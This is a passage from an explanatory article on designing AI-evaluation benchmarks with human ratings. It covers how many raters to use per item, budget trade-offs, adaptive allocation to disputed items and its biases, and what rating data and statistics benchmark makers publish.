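Suppose two models, A and B, label a fifth of the comments differently, and people disagree about those comments as much as about the rest. The best K for comparing the models is still about nine. With 172 comments, A's measured lead in the share of ratings matched has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the $10,000 benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 5 points. Detecting a lead half that size with the same probability would cost about $40,000.

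### Expensive items and other metrics

Dorner and Hardt make an exception to their one-label rule when items cost more than a trivial amount. Suppose each label is right 75% of the time. Going from one label to three per item raises the better model's expected lead in accuracy by 37.5%. On a fixed budget, the extra labels would cut the number of items by two thirds if items were free, but only from 238 to 217 if each item costs $40. With $40 items, the lead therefore becomes about 31% larger relative to chance variation.

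At these prices, the same calculation gives nine as the best K for accuracy too. Nine is probably too high for most real benchmarks, because the calculation assumes that every item is equally hard to label. Dorner and Hardt show that equal difficulty is the best case for majority voting when label errors are independent of the models' errors. Three labels per item become better than one once an item costs about 1.25 times as much as a rating.

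Collecting several labels per item can also help when the labels are used for training. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, trained classifiers on labels that were right 60% of the time. When an item cost three times as much as a label, buying five labels per item generally produced better classifiers than buying one. The advantage grew as items became more expensive.

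The cost formula does not hold for total variation, because A's expected lead on that metric changes with K. A team has to simulate designs of equal cost instead. For the comment that 70% of people find toxic, with model B at 60%, $10,000 buys these designs:

| K | Items | A's lead in total variation, divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 41 | 4.7 |

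Expensive items strengthen the case for large panels here. However, the calculation treats all 41 comments as alike, which makes the last design look better than it would be in practice.

### Extra raters for disputed items

A team can collect more ratings for some items than for others. Collecting nine ratings for a comment that every rater considers harmless seems wasteful when another comment has split its raters five to four.

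Several studies found that collecting more ratings for some items than for others saves money. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a system that cancels planned repeat ratings when they are likely to be redundant, which can cut costs by 35% while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) reports that adapting the number of raters to each item's difficulty gave 88% accuracy on a weather sentiment dataset with an average of six raters per item. Using the same number of raters for every item required twelve per item to reach that accuracy.

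Both results are about recovering a single label, so they don't show that uneven allocation ranks models better or preserves the spread of opinion. Dorner and Hardt mention, but don't formally analyse, a simple version of uneven allocation for two categories, in which a third person rates an item only if the first two disagree. This always gives the same label as a three-person vote. If each label is right 75% of the time, it takes 2.4 ratings per item on average instead of three. If items cost nothing, though, collecting one label per item still looks better however reliable the raters are, based on a rough comparison of the better model's lead with the chance variation in that lead.

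Before collecting any ratings, a team could also predict which items people will disagree on. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, and suggests assigning more raters to items likely to cause it. But its models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing camps, so those items could end up with too few raters.

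Giving more ratings to the items whose first ratings are most divided can do worse than spreading ratings evenly. Ipeirotis and colleagues started with three labels per item and kept adding labels to the most evenly split items. This helped at first but later did worse than even allocation. When labels are right 60% of the time, 23% of unanimous sets of three are wrong, and those items never received more labels. An item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels still counted as disputed, even though its majority was almost certainly right.

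Their better rule estimates the probability that each item's current majority label is wrong, and assigns the next labels to the items where that probability is highest. It initially assumes that every true share of positive labels is equally likely, so the probability is 31% after a two-to-one split, 6% after three matching labels and practically zero after a 600-to-400 split. This rule did substantially better than dividing the labels evenly among items.

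Even a good rule for when to add raters can bias a score that uses the spread of opinion. Suppose 70% of people find a comment toxic. Three people rate it, and seven more rate it only if the first three disagree. The first three agree 37% of the time, usually on "toxic", and the dataset then records no disagreement. Across many such comments, the average recorded share of "toxic" ratings is 76% instead of 70%. This favours a model that always answers "toxic".

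The average of the first three ratings has no such bias, so a team can compute the score from those three and use the extra ratings to study disagreement. It should also average the ratings within each item before averaging over items. Otherwise, if 90 comments have three ratings each and 10 disputed comments have 30 each, the disputed comments would have more than half the weight in the score.

A team comparing the accuracy of two models with fixed answers can safely allocate ratings unevenly by skipping the items on which the models give the same answer. Those items can't change which model leads, whatever their labels are. If the models differ on a fifth of the items, the team can skip the ratings for the other four fifths. But the resulting dataset won't show how accurate either model is, and it won't work for testing later models.

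### What to publish with the benchmark

Benchmark makers should publish every individual rating if privacy allows. Dorner and Hardt point out that if only the majority labels are available, no one else can study the disagreement or combine the ratings differently. Other teams also couldn't use the data to estimate the two variances for their own benchmarks.

Each rater should have a random identifier that stays the same across items. Otherwise, no one can tell whether ten harsh ratings came from ten people or one. The identifier shouldn't be the person's account name on a work platform, because that can reveal who they are. Detailed demographic information can too, so broad groups are safer.

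The documentation should give K or, if K varies, the number of ratings for each item and the rule that determined it. It should also explain how the ratings become a label, including what happens in a tie. If five raters split 2-1-1-1 across four categories, the first category has a plurality but not a majority. Two teams with the same ratings could therefore publish different gold labels if one used a plurality vote and the other required a majority.

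Benchmark makers should publish a confidence interval for the difference between models' scores, since separate intervals for each model don't account for both having answered the same items. They should say whether the interval covers variation among items, raters and repeated model runs, and how many times each model answered. They should also give the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect, so that readers can tell when a lead is too small to be reliable.
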